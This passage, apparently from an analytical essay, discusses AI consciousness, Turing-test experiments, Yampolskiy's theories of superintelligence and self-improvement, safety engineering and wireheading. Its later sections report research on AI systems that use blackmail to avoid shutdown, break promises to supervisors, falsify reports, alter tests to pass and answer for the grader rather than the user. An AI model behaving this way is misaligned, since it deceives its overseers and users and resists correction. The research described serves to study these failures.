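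He concludes that none of these candidates amounts to a lasting self, and that there is no ultimately right answer about which one is the chatbot. That changes the book's question about how an AI would feel when some of its copies faced destruction, because for a chatbot we would first have to decide which candidate was facing it. He was considering systems from early 2024 that kept no memory between conversations. Many later systems do keep such memories, which gives them a little more of a personal history. He also disclosed that he worked for Google and owned shares in its parent company, which has a commercial interest in how people regard chatbots.

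The dispute over chatbots' characters continued in 2026. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Keeling and Street argue that the characters have minds. Simon argues that if a language model were conscious, its experience would belong to the underlying computation, and not automatically to the character. If Simon is right, we could learn little from a chatbot's cheerful conversation about whether anything was suffering.

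In September 2026 Shanahan and Seth, with 12 co-authors, published a long report on how to assess AI consciousness, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). They ask what consciousness depends on and leave aside what it is. They distinguish five possible levels: outward behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the workings of a living organism, and an organism's dealings with its environment. They assess the evidence at each level, then average the results, weighting each level by how likely it is to be the one that matters.

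A simplified example with two levels shows how much the weights affect the answer. Suppose two people agree that a chatbot has a 70% chance of being conscious if computation is what matters, and a 1% chance if life is. One of them is 90% confident in computation and gets 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 63%. The other is 90% confident in life and gets about 8%. For current language models, Chandaria and colleagues get figures from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is and does not measure the probability of consciousness.

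The method assumes that researchers can discover which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. That fits Seth's view better than the one Shanahan defended in 2024, but the report notes that its authors don't all share every view in it. It is still much less dismissive than "no-one at home".

The report also describes the harm that mistakes in either direction could do. If people treat unconscious machines as conscious, they may give them money and rights that people and animals need more. Political rights for machines might also make AI less safe, for example by forbidding intrusive monitoring or tests that deceive a model. Treating conscious machines as unconscious may cause suffering on an enormous scale, because companies can run many copies at high speed.

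## Yampolskiy's theory of superintelligent machines

Shanahan described possible machines and asked how people should treat them, whereas Yampolskiy wanted to prove things about them. *Artificial Superintelligence* gathers papers he had written over the previous few years, and its headings follow those papers closely. Most of the theory is in three chapters, on the problems an intelligent machine would have to solve, the range of minds that could exist, and the limits on a machine's ability to improve itself.

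### AI-complete problems

Long before Yampolskiy, researchers called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would in effect require building a human-level AI. Understanding language was a common example, because a conversation can turn to any subject. Yampolskiy tried to put this loose idea in mathematical terms in a 2012 conference paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, and returned to it in *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013).

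Yampolskiy's model was NP-completeness, an idea from computer science. NP is the class of problems, such as a giant sudoku, whose answers a computer can check quickly, even if finding an answer takes impossibly long. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

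Yampolskiy defines his own classes with the help of a "human oracle". In computer science an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question, and nobody has to explain how. The human oracle takes in a string of text and returns whatever answer people could give. One version has the abilities of every human being combined, and another gives the average person's answer. He took the formal model from Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, who had worked out how to measure the difficulty of a computation that includes a person. His definitions are:

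- **AI problem:** a problem that the human oracle can solve.
- **AI-complete:** an AI problem into which a computer can convert any other AI problem in polynomial time.
- **AI-hard:** a problem at least as hard as an AI-complete one, because a computer with a ready solution to it could solve some AI-complete problem in polynomial time. People may be unable to solve it.
- **AI-easy:** a problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can consult an oracle for some AI problem.

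The first problem he classifies is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. He argues that it is AI-complete:

1. People can pass the test by definition, so it is an AI problem.
2. Every AI problem consists of a written question to which people could write an answer.
3. A judge can ask that question during the test and expect that answer.
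4. Converting any AI problem into a Turing test therefore takes no longer than copying out the question.

Question answering is also AI-complete, because a machine that could answer any question, taking account of what the judge had said before, could pass the Turing test. So is understanding speech, because ordinary software can read any question aloud to a machine that understands speech, which could then answer it. Chess is not AI-complete, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to represent most questions.

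The third step of the proof has a gap. A judge expects the answer that a person would give, and for a hard question that is often "I don't know". If the judge asks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a machine can say it doesn't know one and still seem human, but it has not solved the problem. The oracle that combines everyone's abilities doesn't help, because a contestant who could do everything that anyone can do would obviously be a machine. The argument works much better for questions that almost any adult can answer, and then only if the judge can ask as many as needed.

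### Short tests and unrestricted ones

In an experiment by Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. The study was later published in PNAS. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, notes that the models scored lower without a character to play.

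A score of 73% is odd, because a perfect imitation of a person should be taken for the human only half the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, regard any score above 50% as a sign of a flaw in the test. They point out that a typical conversation had about eight messages, and that only 76% of judges recognised ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966. If nearly a quarter of the judges took ELIZA for the person, many of them were not asking probing questions.

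Rahimov and his co-authors tried one language model in two versions of the test. In the simple version, judges chatted with it for two minutes and guessed whether it was human. In the harder one, each judge had five minutes to compare it with a real person who was trying to help the judge, and both of them earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. The model passed the simple test and failed the harder one. The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it does not show how much the extra time mattered.

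In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Rahimov and colleagues removed the time limit for an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and report that judges identified it as a machine in 97% of cases. The model may have failed because it was weaker than GPT-4.5, rather than because judges had more time. Models have since passed in 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. They don't deceive everyone in every setting, but Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, found that people still sometimes mistook models for humans when 17 people and 19 language models chatted in rooms of four for three minutes at a time.

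None of these results conflicts with Yampolskiy's theory, because his proof concerns a test in which the judge can ask anything. In four messages, a judge can't find out whether a contestant could learn an unfamiliar board game, follow a long argument or plan a wedding. An unrestricted test could include all of these and last for weeks. A machine can therefore pass the five-minute test without being able to do everything a person can. Headlines about machines passing the Turing test don't mean that anyone has solved an AI-complete problem in Yampolskiy's sense.

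Programming is a better test of the theory, because people now use AI for it every day. Yampolskiy defined it as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets every requirement, including the unstated ones. For example, a student asked to write a noughts-and-crosses game knows that it shouldn't take an hour to make a move. He classed programming as AI-hard because a machine that could write any program could pass the Turing test. For each remark the judge made, it could write a program that replied as a person would. Programming is not AI-complete by his definition, because people might be unable to write some programs, such as one that passes the Turing test.

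In 2012 no machine could program outside narrow domains. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Such a machine need not match people at everything else, even though Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as matching human intelligence. That class describes a problem as a whole, including its worst cases. Delivery firms, for example, find good routes for their vans every day, although finding the very best route is as hard as any problem in NP. Employers and forecasters would most like to know how much of programming a machine might do before it could do all of it, but they can't work that out from Yampolskiy's label.

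The older, looser idea behind the theory, that understanding language and interpreting pictures both need general intelligence, has held up rather well. If it is right, we would expect progress on one to help with the other, and the same kind of large neural network now handles language, pictures and code.

### Counting minds

Yampolskiy's next subject is the range of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, begins with the same premise as whole brain emulation: if the mind is a physical process, a computer can simulate it. His argument then goes as follows:

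1. Every mind, including a human one, corresponds to some computer program.
2. A computer stores a program as a finite string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number.
3. Each mind therefore has its own number, and someone could in principle list all minds in numerical order.
4. The list never ends. Take a mind whose favourite number is 7, copy it and change the favourite to 8, then to 9, and so on.

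A set like this is countably infinite, meaning that its members can be matched one to one with the whole numbers. Yampolskiy describes a simple procedure that would eventually produce every mind by going through the whole numbers in turn and keeping those that encode one. Recognising those numbers is difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has some particular property, and being a mind is presumably such a property. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on each check, but any limit would miss the minds that take longer to identify.

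Yampolskiy concludes that there is a smallest mind but no largest one. He also calls minds "theoretically immortal", because the number that encodes a mind exists whether or not any computer is running it. The same reasoning applies to anything that can be encoded as a number, including the lost plays of Sophocles. He also argues that some minds have so many more possible states than a human brain that no person could fully understand them. That may be so, but engineers can tell whether a bridge will hold without tracking every molecule in it.

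Human minds are all much alike compared with the full range of possible programs, even though about 7 billion people were alive when Yampolskiy wrote and perhaps 100 billion had ever lived. He illustrates this with a picture borrowed from Yudkowsky, a huge map on which all of humanity fits inside one tiny circle. The picture is a good corrective to the assumption that an intelligent machine must think like a person.

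Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds does not show how different they are. Minds with different favourite numbers could be identical in every way that matters. Another of his proofs adds a delay after each step of a program, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second and so on, which gives an endless series of minds that differ only in speed.

Two years later, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) made a stronger claim in *Artificial Fun*. They conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, since people can carry out only a limited number of the possible ways of thinking. Counting minds does not show this, because "most" has no meaning in an infinite set until someone decides how to weigh the members. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even if we list them in the usual order, but only a third do if we list two odd numbers for every even one.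 The delay argument also provides infinitely many minds that are too slow to be useful.

Even if it did, it would not follow that AI is dangerous, because the danger depends on which minds people build. Developers choose designs that do something useful rather than picking programs at random, and lately they have trained most of them on human writing. The map allows for dangerous machines, but so does Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which doesn't depend on counting minds. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how likely actual methods of building AI are to produce a dangerous mind, and we can't work that out from set theory.

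### Three levels of self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can improve itself repeatedly. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes this ability from two software behaviors that are more ordinary.

**Modification** changes a program without improving it. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code so that security software won't recognise them, but they still do the same thing.

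**Improvement** makes a program better at its job. A genetic algorithm, for example, tries many variations of a solution, keeps the best and varies those again. The gains are often large at first but then shrink, because the program adjusts its settings and rarely finds a fundamentally better method.

**Recursive improvement** makes a program better at improving itself. The program could replace its whole method more than once, and each version would be better than the last at designing its successor. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive improvement, but buying more memory would not. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that nobody had built such a program.

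His best example of the difference is a program that makes other programs run faster. Its makers can also run it on its own code. He supposes that this makes it 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and that it stops improving after a few more rounds. After two rounds it runs at 1.2 × 1.03, or about 1.24, times its original speed, and any later gains are tiny. The program works faster but has no new methods for speeding programs up, so it soon finds nothing left to improve.

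The philosopher David Chalmers had set out what an intelligence explosion would need instead. His version of Good's argument, in which each machine designs a slightly better one, assumes what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. When the thesis holds, gains compound. When it fails, they may not add up to much. If the first gain is 3% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the total is

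1.03 × 1.027 × 1.0243 × … ≈ 1.35.

A machine like that could go on improving for ever and never reach one and a half times its original intelligence.

### Limits on self-improvement

Yampolskiy lists many reasons why the thesis might fail. Physics limits how fast any computer can work and how much energy it needs. Some problems leave no room for improvement, such as draughts, which a program has already solved, and no amount of intelligence will solve a problem that has no solution. He accepts that the physical limits are probably very far away, so a machine could far surpass us before it reached them.

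Other difficulties would arise much sooner. A machine has to determine whether a change is an improvement, which is hard to do when a new version might be better at chess but worse at poker. It would also have to test for a level of intelligence above its own, which nobody knows how to do. Small bugs that do no immediate harm might pass from one version to the next and build up, as mutations do in living things, until the machine broke down or could no longer evaluate its successors. And a machine might be too complicated to understand itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which isn't clever enough to work out how a squirrel's brain operates. Greater intelligence might not solve this problem, because it would also make the machine's mind more complicated.

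Yampolskiy reports one mathematical bound, from Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression. Mahoney imagines a series of programs in which each writes the next, and each is better than the last at achieving a fixed goal. The information in the *n*th program, measured by the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. This is because you can reconstruct the *n*th program from just the original program and the number *n*, by running the series and stopping at the right place. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits, so the millionth program contains at most about 20 bits more than the first.

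Yampolskiy takes this to mean that self-improvement could add very little knowledge in practice. But a program can gain ability without gaining much information in this sense. The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine what perfect play is, so a program that worked out perfect play from them would gain almost no information, yet it would never lose to anyone who played less than perfectly. The bound also applies only to a system that learns nothing from outside. A machine that ran experiments or read the news could take in as much new information as it had time for.

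Yampolskiy also argues that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He says the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, a child who can't do algebra today but learns it by next year could do it all along, and nobody has ever learned anything. The argument shows only that a machine can't gain an ability it had no way of gaining.

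In the same chapter, Yampolskiy presents his convergence theory, which predicts that self-improving machines of any original design would end up with the same software if they were all aiming at superintelligence. He reasons that if intelligence has a maximum, they will all reach it and then, to run faster, cut their programs down to the smallest that can achieve it. The result would be a practical version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes perfectly rational decisions but would need infinite computing power. He infers from this that a single decision maker would control everything, and that identical machines in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, because each could predict the other.

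Yampolskiy calls this a theorem in a section heading but an "intuition" in the text, which is more accurate. He lists several conditions under which it would fail, for example if intelligence has no maximum or if several equally short programs reach it. The shortest program is also often a slow one. A program that tries every possible answer in turn takes only a few lines, but it may need longer to finish than the sun will last. Identical software also would not give two machines identical goals. Two machines with the same design could still compete for the same field if one had the goal of making paperclips and the other of counting blades of grass.

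### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's reply

A year after Yampolskiy posted his paper on self-improvement, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) but drew a more sceptical conclusion. Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He also noted that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

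In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined each of Walsh's six objections. He found that his own paper had raised almost all of them, but he now thought they were weaker than they looked, and he considered an intelligence explosion more likely than Walsh did.

Walsh's first objection is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. This is hard to take seriously as evidence, as he partly admits by calling for an experiment on a simulated dog. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the better answer that a machine might also come to represent problems in more powerful ways, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as its speed.

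Walsh also asks why an intelligence explosion should start at human intelligence, which is only one level on a scale from cockroaches through mice to people and beyond. Yampolskiy thinks human intelligence is a special threshold because the Church-Turing thesis implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. But an old home computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything any other computer can, and nobody expects one to start an intelligence explosion. A simpler reply would be that the threshold is the ability to do AI research, which humans happen to have.

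On diminishing returns, Walsh supposes that each gain is half the size of the one before. If the first gain is half of the machine's starting intelligence, the total never gets past double. Yampolskiy answers that some series of shrinking gains have no limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose sum eventually exceeds any number. The table compares these patterns with the steady 3% gains of Barrat's Busy Child.

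| Size of each gain | Intelligence after 10 rounds (start = 1) | After 234 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% every round | 1.3 | about 1,000 | none |
| 3%, then a tenth smaller each time | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| ½, ¼, ⅛ … of the starting level (Walsh) | just under 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ½, ⅓, ¼ … of the starting level (Yampolskiy) | 3 | 6 | none |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but a series can grow without limit and still grow far too slowly to matter. In his example, the machine needs 12,366 rounds to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start. At 12 minutes a round, roughly the Busy Child's pace, that would take more than three months, and becoming a hundred times as intelligent would take vastly longer than the universe has existed. His more useful reply is that a machine that gets better at research may also find bigger improvements, so the gains need not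 shrink. Neither writer had data on which pattern real AI systems would follow.

Walsh's last two objections are that intelligence may have a limit and that there are problems no computer can solve. Yampolskiy replies that the limit may be too high to matter and that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems. Both replies are fair, but he goes too far when he suggests that quantum computers or "hypercomputation" would avoid most of these restrictions. Quantum computers can't solve the problems that are impossible for ordinary ones, and in his 2015 paper he had reported an argument that nobody could build a machine that could.

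Walsh's remaining objection, which he considered one of his strongest, is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning. People had made those improvements. Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably the strongest of the six objections, but answers that a superintelligence would by definition also be better than people at AI research. His answer assumes the machine already exists and does not explain how it would come about.

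### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work that Walsh said people had to do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to the securities filing that Infobae reported, the code contributed per engineer each day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

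In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy distinguished direct self-improvement, in which a system makes every change to itself, from indirect self-improvement, in which it works with people or other AI systems. He expected mixed teams to do well, as they had in chess, and thought a limited version already existed because programmers were using better and better software to write AI. He hesitated to call that self-improvement, since the software was changing but the scientists were not. Claude's role in 2026 goes well beyond that of a programming tool, though people still supervise it.

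The figures are an answer to Walsh's point about deep learning, but they don't establish Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Claude's share of the research could rise quickly even if each new model brought a smaller gain than the last. A 45-fold increase in code also need not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments and training runs still take time. To test the thesis, we would need to know how much each generation of models improves the next, and whether that amount is growing.

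The share still matters because it limits how much AI can speed up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about a third faster. If AI led half the work, the whole could go at most twice as fast. At 90% it could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes as people give up the last few parts of the job. This calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with work led by people, so research may already be going faster than it suggests.

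Yampolskiy also asked whether people could pause a self-improving system at any moment and for as long as they liked. While the improvement is indirect, it is fairly clear that they can, because a company decides when to train its next model and can wait. Once a system makes every change to itself, a pause will work only if the system allows it or its makers can force it to stop.

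## Yampolskiy's AI safety engineering

If a self-improving machine might one day ignore an order to stop, its makers need to know it is safe before they start it. Yampolskiy thought that most people working on this problem around 2011 were wrong to try to give machines morals. He wanted them to treat safety as a branch of engineering.

### The case against machine ethics

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) rejects machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. He first presented the paper at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011 and later reused much of it in the book.

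Yampolskiy's main objection to giving machines a moral code is that people disagree about values. Philosophers had proposed Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism (roughly, doing whatever produces the most happiness) or Jewish moral teaching, and he thinks no such code could satisfy all of humanity. He could have added Chace's point that moral ideas change.

Moral disagreement is a good reason not to build a machine that settles every moral question, but a weaker reason to leave morals out altogether. A Kantian and a utilitarian will argue about whether to lie to a murderer, but both think it wrong to poison a village for a better harvest. Even a machine built to follow only the moral rules that nearly everyone accepts would be much safer than one with no moral rules.

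Yampolskiy also argues that a moral machine could still act disastrously. In a July 2013 interview with MIRI, he said he was particularly concerned about machines making "live or die" decisions. Some researchers had proposed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if its moral judgments look like a person's. People sometimes lie, steal and kill, so a machine that matched them would presumably do so too. But this is an objection to a low standard, and a supporter of machine ethics can reply that a machine doesn't have to copy the average person's faults.

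Yampolskiy would rather have machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding". He follows Hanson, who compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they care mainly that the country will respect their property, and much less about whether its citizens share their values. The comparison leaves out who makes the law. Retired people can rely on the courts because other citizens rely on them too, but machines that far surpassed us might not need the laws that protect us, and could change them.

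### Proof of safety

Yampolskiy's alternative draws on computer security. A security engineer assumes that something will eventually find every weakness in a system, so a safety mechanism that usually works is not enough. Yampolskiy set researchers the "grand challenge" of designing a safety mechanism that still works after a machine has redesigned itself thousands of times without human help. Ideally, each new version would come with a proof of its safety that outsiders could check.

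The challenge is hard because small risks accumulate. If each redesign had an independent 99.9% chance of leaving the mechanism intact, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. For a 99% chance of survival, each redesign's risk of failure could be no more than about 1 in 100,000. A proof would avoid this problem, because a valid proof holds every time. Checking a proof can also be much easier than finding one, so people might be able to check the work of a machine far cleverer than they are.

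Yampolskiy himself reports doubts about this. Some people think the challenge has no solution, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. More complex systems have more errors, and a single bug in a self-improving system would cancel every guarantee. A short circuit could also alter a machine after its makers had proved the design safe, since the proof covers the design and not the hardware that runs it.

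He says less about a difficulty that comes before these, which is defining "safe" precisely enough for a mathematical proof. Programmers can prove that a program never divides by zero because everyone knows what that means. To prove that it never harms anyone, they would have to decide whether harm includes hurt feelings, lost jobs and risks people freely accept. Those are questions about values, so defining safety still requires machine ethics.

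Unlike Yampolskiy, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, think an intelligence explosion makes a machine ethics necessary. They recommend basing it on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Yampolskiy went some way towards this view. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) still criticise machine ethics, but they base safety engineering on "maximizing for what humans value" and ask for machines that provably keep human-friendly values as they improve. By then the dispute was mostly about method, since both sides wanted machines with good values but Yampolskiy also wanted a guarantee.

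Recent experiments support giving machines values. Chloe Li and colleagues trained language models on documents explaining the reasons for their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour (The Decoder, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, 2026). They then tested the models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could use blackmail or espionage to prevent it. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. Models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them. A model might argue, for example, that a rule against irreversible actions forbade its own deletion.

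OpenAI researchers had a similar result when they added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human wellbeing. Their model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in areas the extra training had not covered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (2026). But Li's team found that concrete guidance worked better than telling a model to behave like an ethical human, which is close to Yampolskiy's complaint about vague morals. A model that misbehaves in 7% of tests also falls far short of the standard he set. These methods make bad behaviour rarer, but they don't prove anything about untested cases.

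### The singularity paradox

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), a companion paper in the same conference volume, surveys other people's proposals. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Like Chace, Yampolskiy gives the example of a machine ordered to make all people happy. It might kill everyone, since there would then be no unhappy people. It could also perform lobotomies, surgically fix permanent smiles on people's faces, or give everyone a daily cocktail of drugs. The machine would choose whichever method was quickest or cheapest.

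Bostrom's orthogonality thesis removes the paradox, because a machine could know what people mean without caring about it. A crooked lawyer can understand what a dead person wanted and still exploit a badly drafted will. Describing the danger as a machine that is "too dumb" is therefore misleading, and it invites the easy reply that a machine without common sense would not be very intelligent.

Yampolskiy sorts the proposed remedies into five classes. The most direct is preventing development. Anthony Berglas suggested outlawing the production of more powerful processors so that AI would run short of computing power. Yampolskiy thinks such laws are highly unlikely to pass, because rich countries need the technology and no world government exists to enforce a ban. Even if one passed, a rogue scientist might break it, so it would be a short-term solution at best. His point about rogue scientists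 and Chace's about hobbyists are weaker now that a leading system needs thousands of chips.

Restricting deployment means limiting a superintelligence's access to the outside world. Yampolskiy devotes a chapter of the book to this confinement, which he thinks might give humanity a little time to find a better solution.

**Incorporation into society** relies on laws, markets or upbringing to control machines. His examples include Hanson's proposal that machines and people live under the same law. Yampolskiy is sceptical because a machine with no legal status or financial responsibilities has little reason to care about such institutions, and he expects that any even slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes in our laws. This worry is sensible, but it counts against his own paper on machine ethics, where he quotes the same proposal with approval and asks for law-abiding machines.

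**Self-monitoring** covers anything that makes a machine limit its own behaviour. Asimov's laws belong here, and Yampolskiy dismisses them because no set of rules can cover every situation. He thinks much better of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wanted a first machine to study human nature, work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then design a superintelligence to match. Yampolskiy thinks a machine that stayed friendly through every redesign would be very likely to work, but that nobody knows how to build one. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since we don't need protection from a machine that always stays friendly.

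The last class, **indirect solutions**, contains nine varied ideas. One is for people to merge with machines through brain implants or by copying their minds into computers, as Kurzweil hoped. Yampolskiy considers this feasible and likely to work, because people would bring their common sense with them. He warns that it could be a Pyrrhic victory, in which we protect humankind but lose our humanity. The merger might also fail because an implant joined to a much faster machine could contribute very little to the combined mind's decisions.

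Yampolskiy also puts the chance that a superintelligence would turn out kind by luck very close to zero, because so many non-human minds are possible. This is the same argument from counting minds that he made earlier, and it is no stronger here. His overall advice, which doesn't depend on that argument, is to pursue every method that has even a small chance of success and doesn't create large new dangers. He allows that the problem may have no solution.

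### Wireheading and literal orders

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, which they did again and again. Yampolskiy uses the term "wireheading" for the same behaviour in a machine, which obtains its reward signal directly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. One chapter of his book covers wireheading, addiction and mental illness in machines.

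Whether a machine has any reason to do this depends on what it maximises. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two chess players, one that tries to reach a winning position on the board and one that tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. Suppose that each wins 60% of its games by honest play, with one point for a win, and that tampering with the sensors makes them falsely report a win 99% of the time but does nothing to win the game.

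| What the machine maximises | Average score from honest play | Average score from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Winning positions on the board | 0.6 | 0 |
| The reward signal | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The second machine tampers with its sensors, and the better it gets at this, the less reason it has to play. It still has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to stop people from interfering, because it would lose its reward if anyone repaired the sensors or switched it off.

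Yampolskiy considers several possible remedies. One is to hide or encrypt the reward function so that the machine can't rewrite it. This protects the rule that turns observations into rewards, but not the observations themselves. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard discusses an imaginary "delusion box" that lets a machine choose what its senses report. A machine with such a box could leave its reward function untouched and feed it false observations that produce high rewards.

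Another remedy is to tie the machine's goal to the real world, as in the first row of the table. That removes the reason to tamper, but for anything more complicated than chess, somebody has to specify which states of the world are good. The specification will be approximate, so its designers will want to correct it later. Hibbard points out that the machine might then work out that a corrected goal would score worse when judged by its current one, and remove the corrections. A third remedy is to have the machine learn its goal from rewards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes two such designs and finds that one of them is as prone to wireheading as an ordinary reward-maximiser. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem remained unsolved for capable self-improving machines, even though many people believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead.

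Perverse instantiation, a term from Bostrom, is a different failure. The machine does change the world, and does what its orders literally require, but in a way its makers never wanted, as with the happiness machine's lobotomies. Yampolskiy suggested that an unambiguous language for giving orders might be a step towards preventing this.

His own example shows why that would not be enough. In logic, which is already free of ambiguity, the order reads "for every *x*, if *x* is a person, then *x* is happy". This statement is true if there are no people, so killing everyone satisfies the order exactly as written. The person giving the order left out something too obvious to mention, and using a more precise language would not help them notice the omission.

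### Models that learn to please their graders

When the book came out, work on wireheading was mostly theory about ideal agents. Since then, companies have trained language models by reinforcement learning on tasks scored by an automatic grader. A model trained this way could learn to do the tasks well, or it could learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. These are hard to tell apart because they look the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

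Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test of whether a model puts its grader's wishes ahead of someone else's. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training, and wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos, about what the grader rewards and what somebody else wants. They trained one copy of each version on documents in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and a second copy on documents in which those wishes were swapped. If the two copies then behaved differently in the direction of the grader's wishes, the model was putting the grader first.

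The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's wishes in its instructions may suspect a test. They also always set the grader's wishes against someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

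| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it predicted would score well. The same was true in a second test, where it had to decide whether to falsify a report to regulators. Its preference for the grader also grew during training on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

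The method also identified models known to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained two models on programming tasks that they learned to pass by altering the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, so the effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when the same experiment was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The two models differ in too many ways to say yet which difference explains the conflicting results.

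Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, may eventually help to explain such differences. It sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the team tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts at one task. A trick that works only on that task can earn a reward every time. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, the same trick can earn a reward at most ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 1,000. Developers vary training to make models more generally capable, so that effect may be hard to separate from the pressure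 towards reward-seeking.

Yampolskiy was right that a machine trained on rewards might come to pursue the reward at the expense of its purpose. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. Stray text showed that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

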